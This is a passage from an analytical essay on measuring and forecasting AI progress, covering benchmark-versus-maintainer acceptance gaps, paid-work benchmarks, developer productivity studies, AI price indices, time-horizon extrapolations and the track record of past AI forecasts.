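In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of software in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, which the benchmark's automated tests also judged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

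Maintainers are inconsistent, so METR also gave them human-written fixes that the projects had already adopted, and they accepted only 68%. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. Even after this correction, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests, and roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests were not good enough to adopt. Some didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written.

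The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the code after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

A constant gap between test scores and acceptance would delay a forecast without changing its slope. A growing gap would be more serious, and METR found that acceptance was rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. But the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best at their release. The evidence that a gap exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is growing.

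### Two tests built from paid work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use tasks from paid work to try to tie scores more closely to the economy. Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, published the Remote Labor Index a month later. GPT-5 was tested on both, and its results look very different.

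| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on professionals' own work | 240 projects, mostly jobs that freelancers had done for pay |
| Typical products | Reports, slides, spreadsheets | Animations, building designs, games, data analysis |
| Average time for a person | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| What human judges decide | Whether the model's work is better or worse than a professional's | Whether a reasonable client would accept the work |
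| GPT-5's result in 2025 | Won or tied 38.8% of comparisons | Completed 1.7% of projects acceptably |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. Language models are good at writing reports, while many of the freelance projects require a model to produce and check video, sound or three-dimensional designs. The freelance projects are also longer, and a client may reject a whole project because one part is bad.

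A score of 50% would also mean different things on the two tests: on GDPval, that judges found the model's work about as good as the professionals' overall, and on the Remote Labor Index, that AI could deliver half of the projects. Neither figure is the share of jobs that AI could do, because both tests provide a written brief and leave out most dealings with clients and colleagues.

These results are over a year old, so they are more useful for comparing the tests than for judging current models. Zhu found that economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor, so tests based on paid work may not measure a distinct skill.

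### Developers with and without AI

Another approach is to measure whether people get more done when they use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Those tasks took 19% longer than the rest, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. At the time, the best models could fix 40% to 52% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified without help.

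The researchers also had people label the activities in recordings of the programmers' screens. These included waiting for the AI, reading its code and cleaning it up, none of which affects a benchmark score.

Other experiments found gains when three companies gave randomly chosen developers a tool that suggests code as they type. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined data on 4,867 developers from these experiments and found that those using the tool completed about 26% more tasks. Less experienced developers gained more. METR's participants were experienced and worked on software they already knew, which could explain some of the difference in results.

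In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason.

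One developer in the trial described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose a developer has two tasks like that and eight others that each take two hours with or without AI. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 20. If the developer submits only the other eight, the trial will find no benefit.

METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. AI probably helped more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but the trials can't show how much more.

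### From more code to more software

Company records cover far more work than a trial can. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year. The measure of output was the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for approval) accepted per engineer.

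By April 2026, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Other things at the company had changed too, so AI may not explain the whole increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, a 46% gain. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at only 14% to 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Those methods probably underestimate an effect that grows with use.

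The extra code looks like real work, even though setting a target for pull requests could have encouraged developers to split their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the gains began when each developer started using AI, with little change when the company announced the target. But He and colleagues couldn't measure how much the extra code was worth.

The extra code also had to go through review. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of submissions that the company accepted fell from 91% to 85%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, which is reassuring, but that measure would miss code that works today and is hard to maintain later.

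In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers to follow work from code to release. Tools that complete code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. But software releases rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan. App stores had moderately more new apps, and total usage did not increase.

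Demirer and colleagues explain this by bottlenecks in the work that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and at zero they would have to be combined in fixed proportions, like the wheels and frame of a bicycle. If coding $A$ and human work $H$ both start at 1 and matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives output of

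$$Y = \left(\frac{A^{-3} + H^{-3}}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Raising $A$ to 2.8, an increase of 180%, raises output by only 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise it by no more than 26%. But if people also did 20% more of their own work, perhaps because the company simplified its approvals, the total gain would be 47%. The equal weights are only illustrative, but the example shows that output could rise substantially without any improvement in the models, or rise very little after they improve a lot.

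Gains from AI can also take time to appear. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and approached double only after about nine months. Other companies may take longer, because this one paid for AI tools without limits on use. He and colleagues note that computers raised productivity from the 1970s to the 1990s only when firms also reorganised their work and trained people.

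Benchmarks also leave out some of the hardest work. AI adoption raised output by 44% in the company's newer code collections, but by only 12% in those created before 2022, where the gain wasn't statistically significant. Newer code may suit AI better because of its age or because of the programming tools it uses, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. A benchmark made mostly of small, self-contained tasks wouldn't show this difference.

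These bottlenecks matter especially for forecasts about AI research. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, argues that this implies coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output, if each line is as useful as before. Others at METR disagree. In the illustration above, eight times as much coding would add only about 26% to output. The actual effect depends on how much of research is coding and how much the extra lines accomplish, which a count of lines doesn't measure.

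### Revenue and adoption

Economic measures are probably the least bad broad summary of how much AI matters. They have some advantages over both scores and lines of code. Customers decide how much better coding is worth compared with better legal advice, so nobody has to set those weights by hand. Economic figures also cover things people already care about. Most people would want to know if unemployment doubled, but few could say what would follow if the ECI reached 200.

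Revenue figures are much less useful for tracking capability. If two AI companies halved their prices in a price war, their revenue could fall while their models did as much work as before. A company might also sell access below cost to attract users, some of whom would leave if they had to pay the full price.

Revenue can also grow faster than useful output. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on Anthropic's Claude Code rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Part of the new spending replaced spending on another tool, Cursor, but someone who used Anthropic's sales to estimate the growth in these developers' output would still greatly overestimate it.

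Adoption figures have the opposite problem. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, so a firm where one person uses a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated half its work. The company that He and colleagues describe would have counted as a user well before its output doubled. The share of firms using AI may therefore rise by only a few percentage points in a year, even if existing users start relying on it much more heavily. In late 2025, the Bureau widened its question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function. The reported share jumped, although firms hadn't suddenly changed what they were doing.

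Sales and adoption also lag behind capability, because companies have to build products and customers have to learn to use them. An AI system that speeds up its developer's own research may earn nothing for months. That speedup would probably show up in tests or internal records before it showed up in sales.

### A price index for AI

Economists have to adjust revenue for prices to measure how much AI people use, which is difficult when the product keeps improving. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared two ways of making this adjustment, using 21,024 posted prices for text and code models.

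The first method follows the price of each existing model from month to month. By this method, the price per token (the small chunk of text that companies charge for) fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. But developers rarely cut the price of an old model. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, and this method doesn't count the improvement. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks software prices in much the same way.

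The second method, a hedonic index, estimates how much more buyers pay for a more capable model and then removes the effect of rising capability. Each month, the change in the index is

$$\Delta I = \Delta \overline{\log p} - \beta\,\Delta \bar{\theta}$$

- $\Delta I$ is the change in the logarithm of the quality-adjusted price.
- $\Delta \overline{\log p}$ is the change in the average logarithm of the price of models on sale.
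- $\Delta \bar{\theta}$ is the change in their average capability.
- $\beta$ is how much the logarithm of the price rises with one more unit of capability.

Quality-adjusted prices fell over the period only because the models improved. Average prices rose by 0.07 a year on the logarithmic scale, while improved capability was worth 0.58 a year. The quality-adjusted price therefore fell by 0.51 a year, or about 40%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

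The index uses capability figures from benchmarks, so problems with the benchmarks affect it too. Zhu linked older and newer tests through ten benchmarks and could check nine of them for signs that they worked differently for models from different years. Six showed such signs, possibly because some models had trained on the questions. When Zhu recalculated everything without those six, the ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the price index did change.

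| How Zhu treated uncertain capability estimates | Yearly fall with all ten | Yearly fall without the six | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew many plausible values for each model | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Moved uncertain estimates towards the average for new models | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Treated every estimate as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

Zhu had chosen the first approach in advance, and its difference of 0.17 could be due to chance. The other two differences are too large for that, but Zhu doesn't know which approach is right.

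The reason is that an index of this kind depends on how far apart the models are as well as their order, which also makes claims about acceleration fragile. With every estimate treated as exact, leaving out the six benchmarks cut the typical value of $\beta$ from 1.00 to 0.48, so the same gain in capability counted for about half as much.

If an AI company's revenue triples in a year while prices fall 7%, as the first method estimates, its customers bought about 3.2 times as much AI. Zhu's hedonic estimates would instead imply that they bought 4.2 to 7.3 times as much, adjusted for quality. Even with a precise revenue figure, the estimated growth in what customers received depends on a capability scale.

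These calculations use list prices, so they miss private discounts. They also use prices per token, but customers usually care about the cost of a finished task. A model with cheaper tokens may use more of them. Zhu tried to estimate prices per task, but had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. The results were too uncertain to show whether the quality-adjusted price of a finished task had risen or fallen.

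## What a trend extrapolation assumes

Forecasters can try to predict when AI will be able to do something without settling what that ability is worth. They usually take a measure that has risen steadily, choose a threshold that would indicate the ability, and extend the trend to estimate when it will reach that threshold. They therefore have to choose the measure, the period of past data, the shape of the curve and the threshold.

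For a measure that doubles at a steady rate, the calculation is

$$t^* = t_0 + T \log_2 \frac{H^*}{H_0}$$

- $t_0$ is the date of the latest measurement, and $H_0$ is its value.
- $T$ is the doubling time, estimated from the chosen stretch of data.
- $H^*$ is the threshold.
- $t^*$ is the forecast date.

The formula itself contains the choice of curve, because it assumes that every doubling takes as long as the last.

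### When AI could do a month of work

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so the horizon would have to double 3.8 times to reach a month. How long that takes depends on which models the forecaster uses to estimate the doubling time. In January 2026, METR estimated the doubling time at 197 days using models since 2019, 131 days using those since 2023 and 89 days using those since 2024.

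The forecaster also has to choose a success rate. METR's best 80% horizon in May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes, which would have to double 5.8 times to reach a month.

| Data used | Doubling time | Month of work at 50% success | Month of work at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | February 2028 | June 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | May 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | October 2027 |

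Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the forecast date 9 to 16 months later, assuming that the 80% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon. Fitting the trend to a different period of data shifts the date by about as much.

Confidence intervals don't cover this second choice, because they are calculated with the starting year fixed. For models since 2023, METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, which would put the 50% date between March and October 2027. The dates from the other two stretches both fall outside that range.

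No choice of starting year is neutral. If the faster progress since 2024 is real and will last, including older models just makes the forecast too slow. If it came partly from changes in the tests, or from a gain that companies can't repeat, the longer record is a better guide. Starting in 2023, as a compromise, mixes a slow year with faster ones, so the resulting figure of 131 days may not describe the pace of any actual period.

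### Four curves through the same data

A steady doubling time is only one way to continue the trend. A Bayesian reanalysis of the Time Horizon 1.1 results compared it with three others.

METR first estimates a horizon for each model and then draws a line through the horizons. The reanalysis estimates everything together, using item response theory. It gives each task a difficulty, which depends on how long the task takes people but can be higher or lower than usual for that length. It gives each AI model an ability, which depends on its release date plus a random amount, since models released on the same day can differ. The reanalysis then tries four curves for how ability changes over time:

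- a straight line, which means a constant doubling time
- a quadratic curve, on which doublings get faster
- a power law, which could bend either way but bent upwards when fitted to these data
- a saturating curve, which levels off

All four fit the past about equally well. Each had a Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted chances of success, of 0.067. But their forecasts differed widely. The saturating curve almost never reached a horizon of one month. One possible threshold for fully automated coding is a horizon of 125 years of human work at 80% success. In the reanalysis, an equal mix of the two upward-bending curves reached that threshold in June 2030 or April 2031, depending on the definition of 80% success, and the straight line reached it roughly 1.7 years later.

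One of METR's researchers replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of these curves would fit the early models badly. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole period best. With the older models added to the reanalysis, the four curves still fitted about equally well, though none fitted the bend in the trend well.

This doesn't make the four futures equally likely. The main data ended with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and the longer horizons measured since then make it less likely that growth was about to level off. But a good fit to past data can't show which curve to use, so much of a long-range forecast comes from what the forecaster already believed.

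The choice of curve matters more for distant thresholds. For example, the first doubling after Opus 4.6 might take 131 days, and each later doubling might take 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

| Each doubling takes | Month of work | 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | April 2027 | November 2028 |
| The same time | June 2027 | March 2031 |
| 10% more time | August 2027 | August 2036 |

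A month of work is 3.8 doublings away, so its three dates are within about five months of each other. A horizon of 125 years is 14.3 doublings away, and its dates span nearly eight years. In the first row, the horizon would become infinite in September 2029. That could describe an AI that can do any human task, however long, but it is a lot to infer from a 10% change in doubling times.

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model has a setting for how quickly doublings of the time horizon speed up. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that changing this setting alone can move the forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the paper, thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the setting's right value.

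Earlier forecasts were just as sensitive to such choices. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gives one forecaster's estimates of when AI would become a superhuman coder. In April 2025, a model based on time horizons gave a median of 2027 and an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039. An update to the model the next month moved the median to 2029 and the interval to 2026 to 2052.

### Two meanings of 80% success

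The 80% horizon can mean two things. One is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length. The other is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks of that length. The second is shorter, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it.

In the reanalysis, the 80% horizon for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5 was about 110 minutes by the first definition and 5 minutes by the second. METR's own figure was 42 minutes. Going from 5 minutes to 110 takes about 4.5 doublings, or 19 months at 131 days per doubling.

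The second definition is more useful for predicting how often a model will succeed at the work it is given. A statistician who works with METR agreed, and had built a similar analysis using that definition. But his 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's, instead of much shorter. He suspected the difference came from tasks whose human times were only estimates. The reanalysis treated errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, which made the tasks seem less predictable than they were. Better human timings would therefore reduce the disagreement, but until then a forecast for "80% success" is uncertain by well over a year.

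### Extending the index

Forecasters can also extend a capability index, as Ho and colleagues did using the method behind the ECI. They found that the leading models had gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that trend for three years, they projected that the best model would score about 4.4 units in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They translated this score into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

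The 17 weeks don't match the paper's formula for converting capability into hours. At 4.4 units, the formula gives about 1,900 hours, or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. Ho and colleagues don't explain the difference. The formula does give 17 weeks if capability is 4.5 units, as in the paper's appendix, and a week has 168 hours. But METR measures its tasks in hours of work, and at 40 hours a week, 4.5 units corresponds to about 70 weeks. A reader who took 17 weeks to mean four months of an employee's time would therefore underestimate the forecast about fourfold.

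The interval is also too narrow. Uncertainty in the slope is enough to produce nearly all of the range from 2.6 to 30 weeks, so the interval includes almost no allowance for errors in the conversion formula. That formula came from models with horizons of a few hours at most, so applying it to horizons of thousands of hours is a second extrapolation.

To test the method, Ho and colleagues made the forecast that someone could have made in September 2024 and compared it with what happened over the next year. The forecast was slightly too low because of reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced that same month and which set every new record afterward. The researchers chose the date to make the test hard, so the small miss is fairly encouraging. But this is only one test, covering one year, and the forecast for 2028 extends three years ahead. That forecast could be too high if growth in computing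 power slows.

The forecast also depends on which years the data cover. The main forecast uses models from 2023 onwards. When the researchers added about 100 scores from earlier years, the slope fell to 0.42 units a year and the forecast for October 2028 fell from 4.5 units to 3.8. The test from September 2024 also missed by more. The conversion formula turns the two forecasts into about 2,800 hours and 210 hours, although they look fairly close on a chart of the index. At the slower pace, the best model would reach 4.5 units about 20 months later, in mid-2030.

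### A threshold for automated coding

Extrapolating a trend gives only a future level of the measure, so a forecaster also has to decide what level corresponds to the event being forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", which it defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

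That definition describes a choice a company would make and doesn't mention task length, so the forecasters have to judge what time horizon an AI would need before a company made that choice. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had required an 80% horizon of three years. Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered this to one year. The new threshold is about 1.6 doublings closer ($\log_2 3$), which brings the date forward by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months.

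His median moved by more than that, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had also cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which shortens every doubling still to come. His threshold is a year of work, or about 2,000 hours, which is 9.3 doublings above the best 80% horizon of May 2026. At a steady four months each, those doublings would take until about June 2029, so his mid-2028 median depends on progress speeding up along the way.

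A reader commenting on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made a simpler estimate that 80% horizons, doubling every 125 days, would reach one month in February 2029. The estimate seems to count all 730 hours in a calendar month. Counting only the 167 working hours would bring the date forward by about nine months, so the choice of which hours to count matters more than the change in Kokotajlo's threshold.

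The AI Futures Project also considers revenue and coding uplift, which is how much AI increases programmers' output. It notes that Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year on an annualized basis nine months after its release, and that Anthropic's total revenue had been growing tenfold each year. In an August 2026 update, it presented uplift and revenue as further methods for forecasting automated coding.

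Each of these measures needs its own threshold. If revenue keeps growing tenfold a year, setting the revenue threshold ten times too high makes the forecast only a year late. But forecasters still have little evidence about how much a company selling automated coders would earn.

Kwa's alternative, in the research note for METR, leaves out time horizons. It tracks the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do, $f$, and assumes that people's work on the remaining tasks limits the overall pace. Research labour then speeds up by a factor of

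$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

Automating half the tasks doubles the speed, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Kwa assumes that AI had automated 25% to 50% of tasks by January 2026, which would mean a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times.

In Kwa's model, $f$ follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. He assumes it must grow by a factor of between 4.5 and 67 to raise automation from 50% to 73%. The model's median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is late 2032.

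This makes the forecast easier to check, because researchers can try to measure uplift directly. It also has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. But the forecast date still depends heavily on the threshold. At the growth rates Kwa assumes for January 2026, effective compute rises about 13-fold a year. Going from 90% automation to 99% would then take between 1.4 and 3.9 years, or less if automation speeds up the research. Someone who thinks 90% is enough to transform the field should therefore expect the change noticeably earlier than late 2032.

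Kwa calls his parameter values educated guesses. He says that testing the model on earlier years probably isn't feasible, because AI automated so little of this work before 2025. His model does not require a forecast of how fast horizons will double, but it depends heavily on how quickly extra capability turns into automation, which is also hard to measure.

### What a date for AGI refers to

Dates for AGI differ even more than dates for automated coding, partly because forecasters use the term for different things. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert on its panel expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute uses a demanding definition, under which an AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

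Comparing that 2050 date with Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date for an automated coder exaggerates the disagreement, because an AI could replace programmers long before it could outperform the best lawyers and therapists. But the different definitions seem to explain only a small part of the gap. The AI Futures Project defines "AGI" as an AI that can match the best human experts in nearly all mental work, which is roughly as demanding as the institute's definition. Superintelligence is harder still, and METR describes the project's fast scenario as reaching it by about mid-2031, only three years after Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder.

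On these figures, definitions account for perhaps three of the roughly 22 years between mid-2028 and 2050. Most of the rest must come from different expectations about speed. The split is rough because the project's two dates come from different runs of its model, and because the panel's median assumes AGI arrives this century.

A higher threshold on the time horizon couldn't explain the gap either. If horizons kept doubling every four months from 12 hours in February 2026, they would double more than 70 times by 2050. Tasks at that horizon would take people hundreds of millions of times longer than the age of the universe, and no reasonable definition of AGI requires that. So anyone who expects AGI in 2050 must think that the trend will slow a lot or that AGI requires something the time horizon doesn't measure.

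These are very different reasons for the same date. If horizons reach a year of work by 2030, that should surprise a forecaster with the first view, but not necessarily one with the second. Asking the panel to forecast time horizons as well as AGI would show how many experts hold each view.

### When errors in the measure matter

People who extrapolate have a good reply to many complaints about their measures. If a measure overstates AI's abilities by a constant factor, correcting it delays the forecast but doesn't change the growth rate. Suppose AI's time horizon for ordinary office work is always a tenth of its horizon on METR's tests. It will then reach any given length 3.3 doublings later, because $\log_2 10$ is about 3.3. With a four-month doubling time, the delay is 13 months. If the office-work horizon is always a hundredth of the measured one, the delay is 27 months.

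In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis notes that it is tempting to treat every caveat as a scaling factor that hardly matters on an exponential. For predicting dates, this is often right. Time horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, but if both double every four months, computer use is only about two years behind. Someone deciding whether to prepare for a change in the next decade could use software tasks as a guide and accept an error of that size.

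The reply works only if the error stays proportional. Let the measured horizon be $H$ and the horizon that matters be $kH$. If $k$ is constant, the two double at the same rate. If $k$ shrinks as models improve, the horizon that matters grows more slowly than the measured one. Suppose the ratio of the measured horizon to the one that matters grows by 25% each time the measured one doubles. The horizon that matters then grows only 1.6-fold in the four months the measured one takes to double, so its own doubling time is 5.9 months. Ten doublings would take 59 months instead of 40.

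Some evidence suggests that errors in the time horizon change over time. When METR revised its task suite, the estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose. Errors in the human times had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, but one of METR's rough corrections for these errors cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

An error like this affects a forecast in two ways. For example, a forecast could extend a line through just two models, the November 2023 version of GPT-4, with a horizon of 3.6 minutes, and Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6's horizon is really 7 hours 38 minutes, the extrapolation starts lower, which delays the forecast date for month-long tasks by about 10 weeks. The line is also less steep, which brings the total delay to about 16 weeks. Errors of the size that METR has found so far move a near-term forecast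 by months, so they can't justify a date decades later.

A missing ability could cause a much longer delay, because no scaling factor can correct for it. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay written when GPT-4 was new, argues that the full difficulty of some problems becomes clear only as people solve the easier parts. Its main example is self-driving cars. Vehicles did well in a competition in 2007, and companies then spent billions of dollars on them. Engineers discovered how many unusual situations remained only after the cars could handle ordinary traffic. People put traffic cones on the cars' bonnets to confuse them, and one car drove into wet concrete. A chart of miles driven without a mistake in good weather would have shown rapid progress but missed most of these situations.

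The essay concludes that dates extrapolated from current abilities will always tend to be too early. "Always" is too strong, and the essay itself warns that AI may master particular tasks unexpectedly quickly. It also observed that models could do only tasks that take a suitable person a few minutes and need no backtracking. That limitation matters much less now that models complete tasks that take a day or more. The essay's doubt that bigger models would develop long-term memory has held up better. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories in the assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues, as GPT-4 had.

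If a job requires several abilities, AI can take it over only when the last of them arrives:

$$t_{\text{job}} = \max(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n)$$

Suppose a job requires long time horizons and lasting memory, and each has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. If the two are independent, there is a 25% chance that AI can do the job by then. Someone who extrapolates the time horizon alone would estimate 50%, and measuring the horizon more accurately wouldn't correct the mistake.

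## How forecasts based on these measures have fared

Enough forecasts of AI progress have now reached their target dates to allow a comparison with what happened. Some were forecasts of scores, such as the best result on a coding benchmark at the end of a year. Others were forecasts of events, such as AI companies earning a certain amount or an AI system taking over a kind of work.

### Forecasts of scores

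In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) took part in a tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
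| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress. But the four results aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have been wrong about all four. Across the 38 tournament questions with known answers, which also covered weapons and clean energy, individual forecasters did not beat a simple program that extended the current trend.

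The institute now surveys a standing panel, whose experts have also underestimated scores. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best 2026 score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, was 14%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

That miss is smaller than it sounds. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Only two of those were new, since earlier models had solved three between them. A model with a true success rate of 20% would solve five or more of 15 problems about one time in six.

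In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes. A further gain of 18 minutes in the remaining seven months would match the experts' median.

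The experts' forecast seems to extend the older, slower trend. A rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours in the 255 days between the start of the survey and the end of the year means one doubling every 216 days, close to METR's long-run average of 196. If the experts had used METR's doubling time since 2024, which is 89 days, they would have forecast about 11 hours.

A different group did much better on benchmarks. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with the results. The last column shows the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the result, which should be about 80% if people judge their own uncertainty well.

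| Question | Value given at the start | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
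| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. OpenAI had run that test itself, whereas the final result came from Epoch AI, whose own best score for o3 was 18.7%. Most of OSWorld's tasks changed in July, so people had forecast results for an earlier version of the test.

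Forecasters can now enter a 2026 edition of the survey. The AI Futures Project says the survey's topics include benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and AI's effect on programmers' output.

### Forecasts of events

Surveys of AI researchers provide the longest record of event forecasts. In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander judged that the median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others. Grace repeated the survey in 2022, and nine milestones came earlier than the new median dates, while none came later. Some had already happened when the researchers answered.

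Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later. Alexander suspects that many respondents had a sense of how many years away "hard but possible" should sound, and gave a similar number whenever they were asked. That habit would make the same people look accurate in one survey and badly wrong in the next.

An influential forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra failed because it relied mainly on a study of one image-recognition task to estimate how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power that AI needs. In a retrospective quoted by a reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Alexander says this task was already easy, with little left to improve. Algorithms for leading models improved by about 200% a year, not the 30% she assumed. Over five years, 200% annual growth multiplies efficiency by 243, while 30% multiplies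 it by less than 4. Cotra's estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, but they couldn't make up for such a large error.

The AI Futures Project has tested its own predictions in more detail. Its AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, described how AI might progress until the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. If the whole scenario ran at that pace, its year of very rapid progress, predicted for 21 to 33 months after publication, would instead last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

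The 65% combines measures that disagree:

- The best SWE-bench Verified score was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached 74.5%.
- The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace or 0.66 times, depending on which of the project's curves counts as the prediction. The graph it first published contained an error.
- OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but its valuation was behind schedule.
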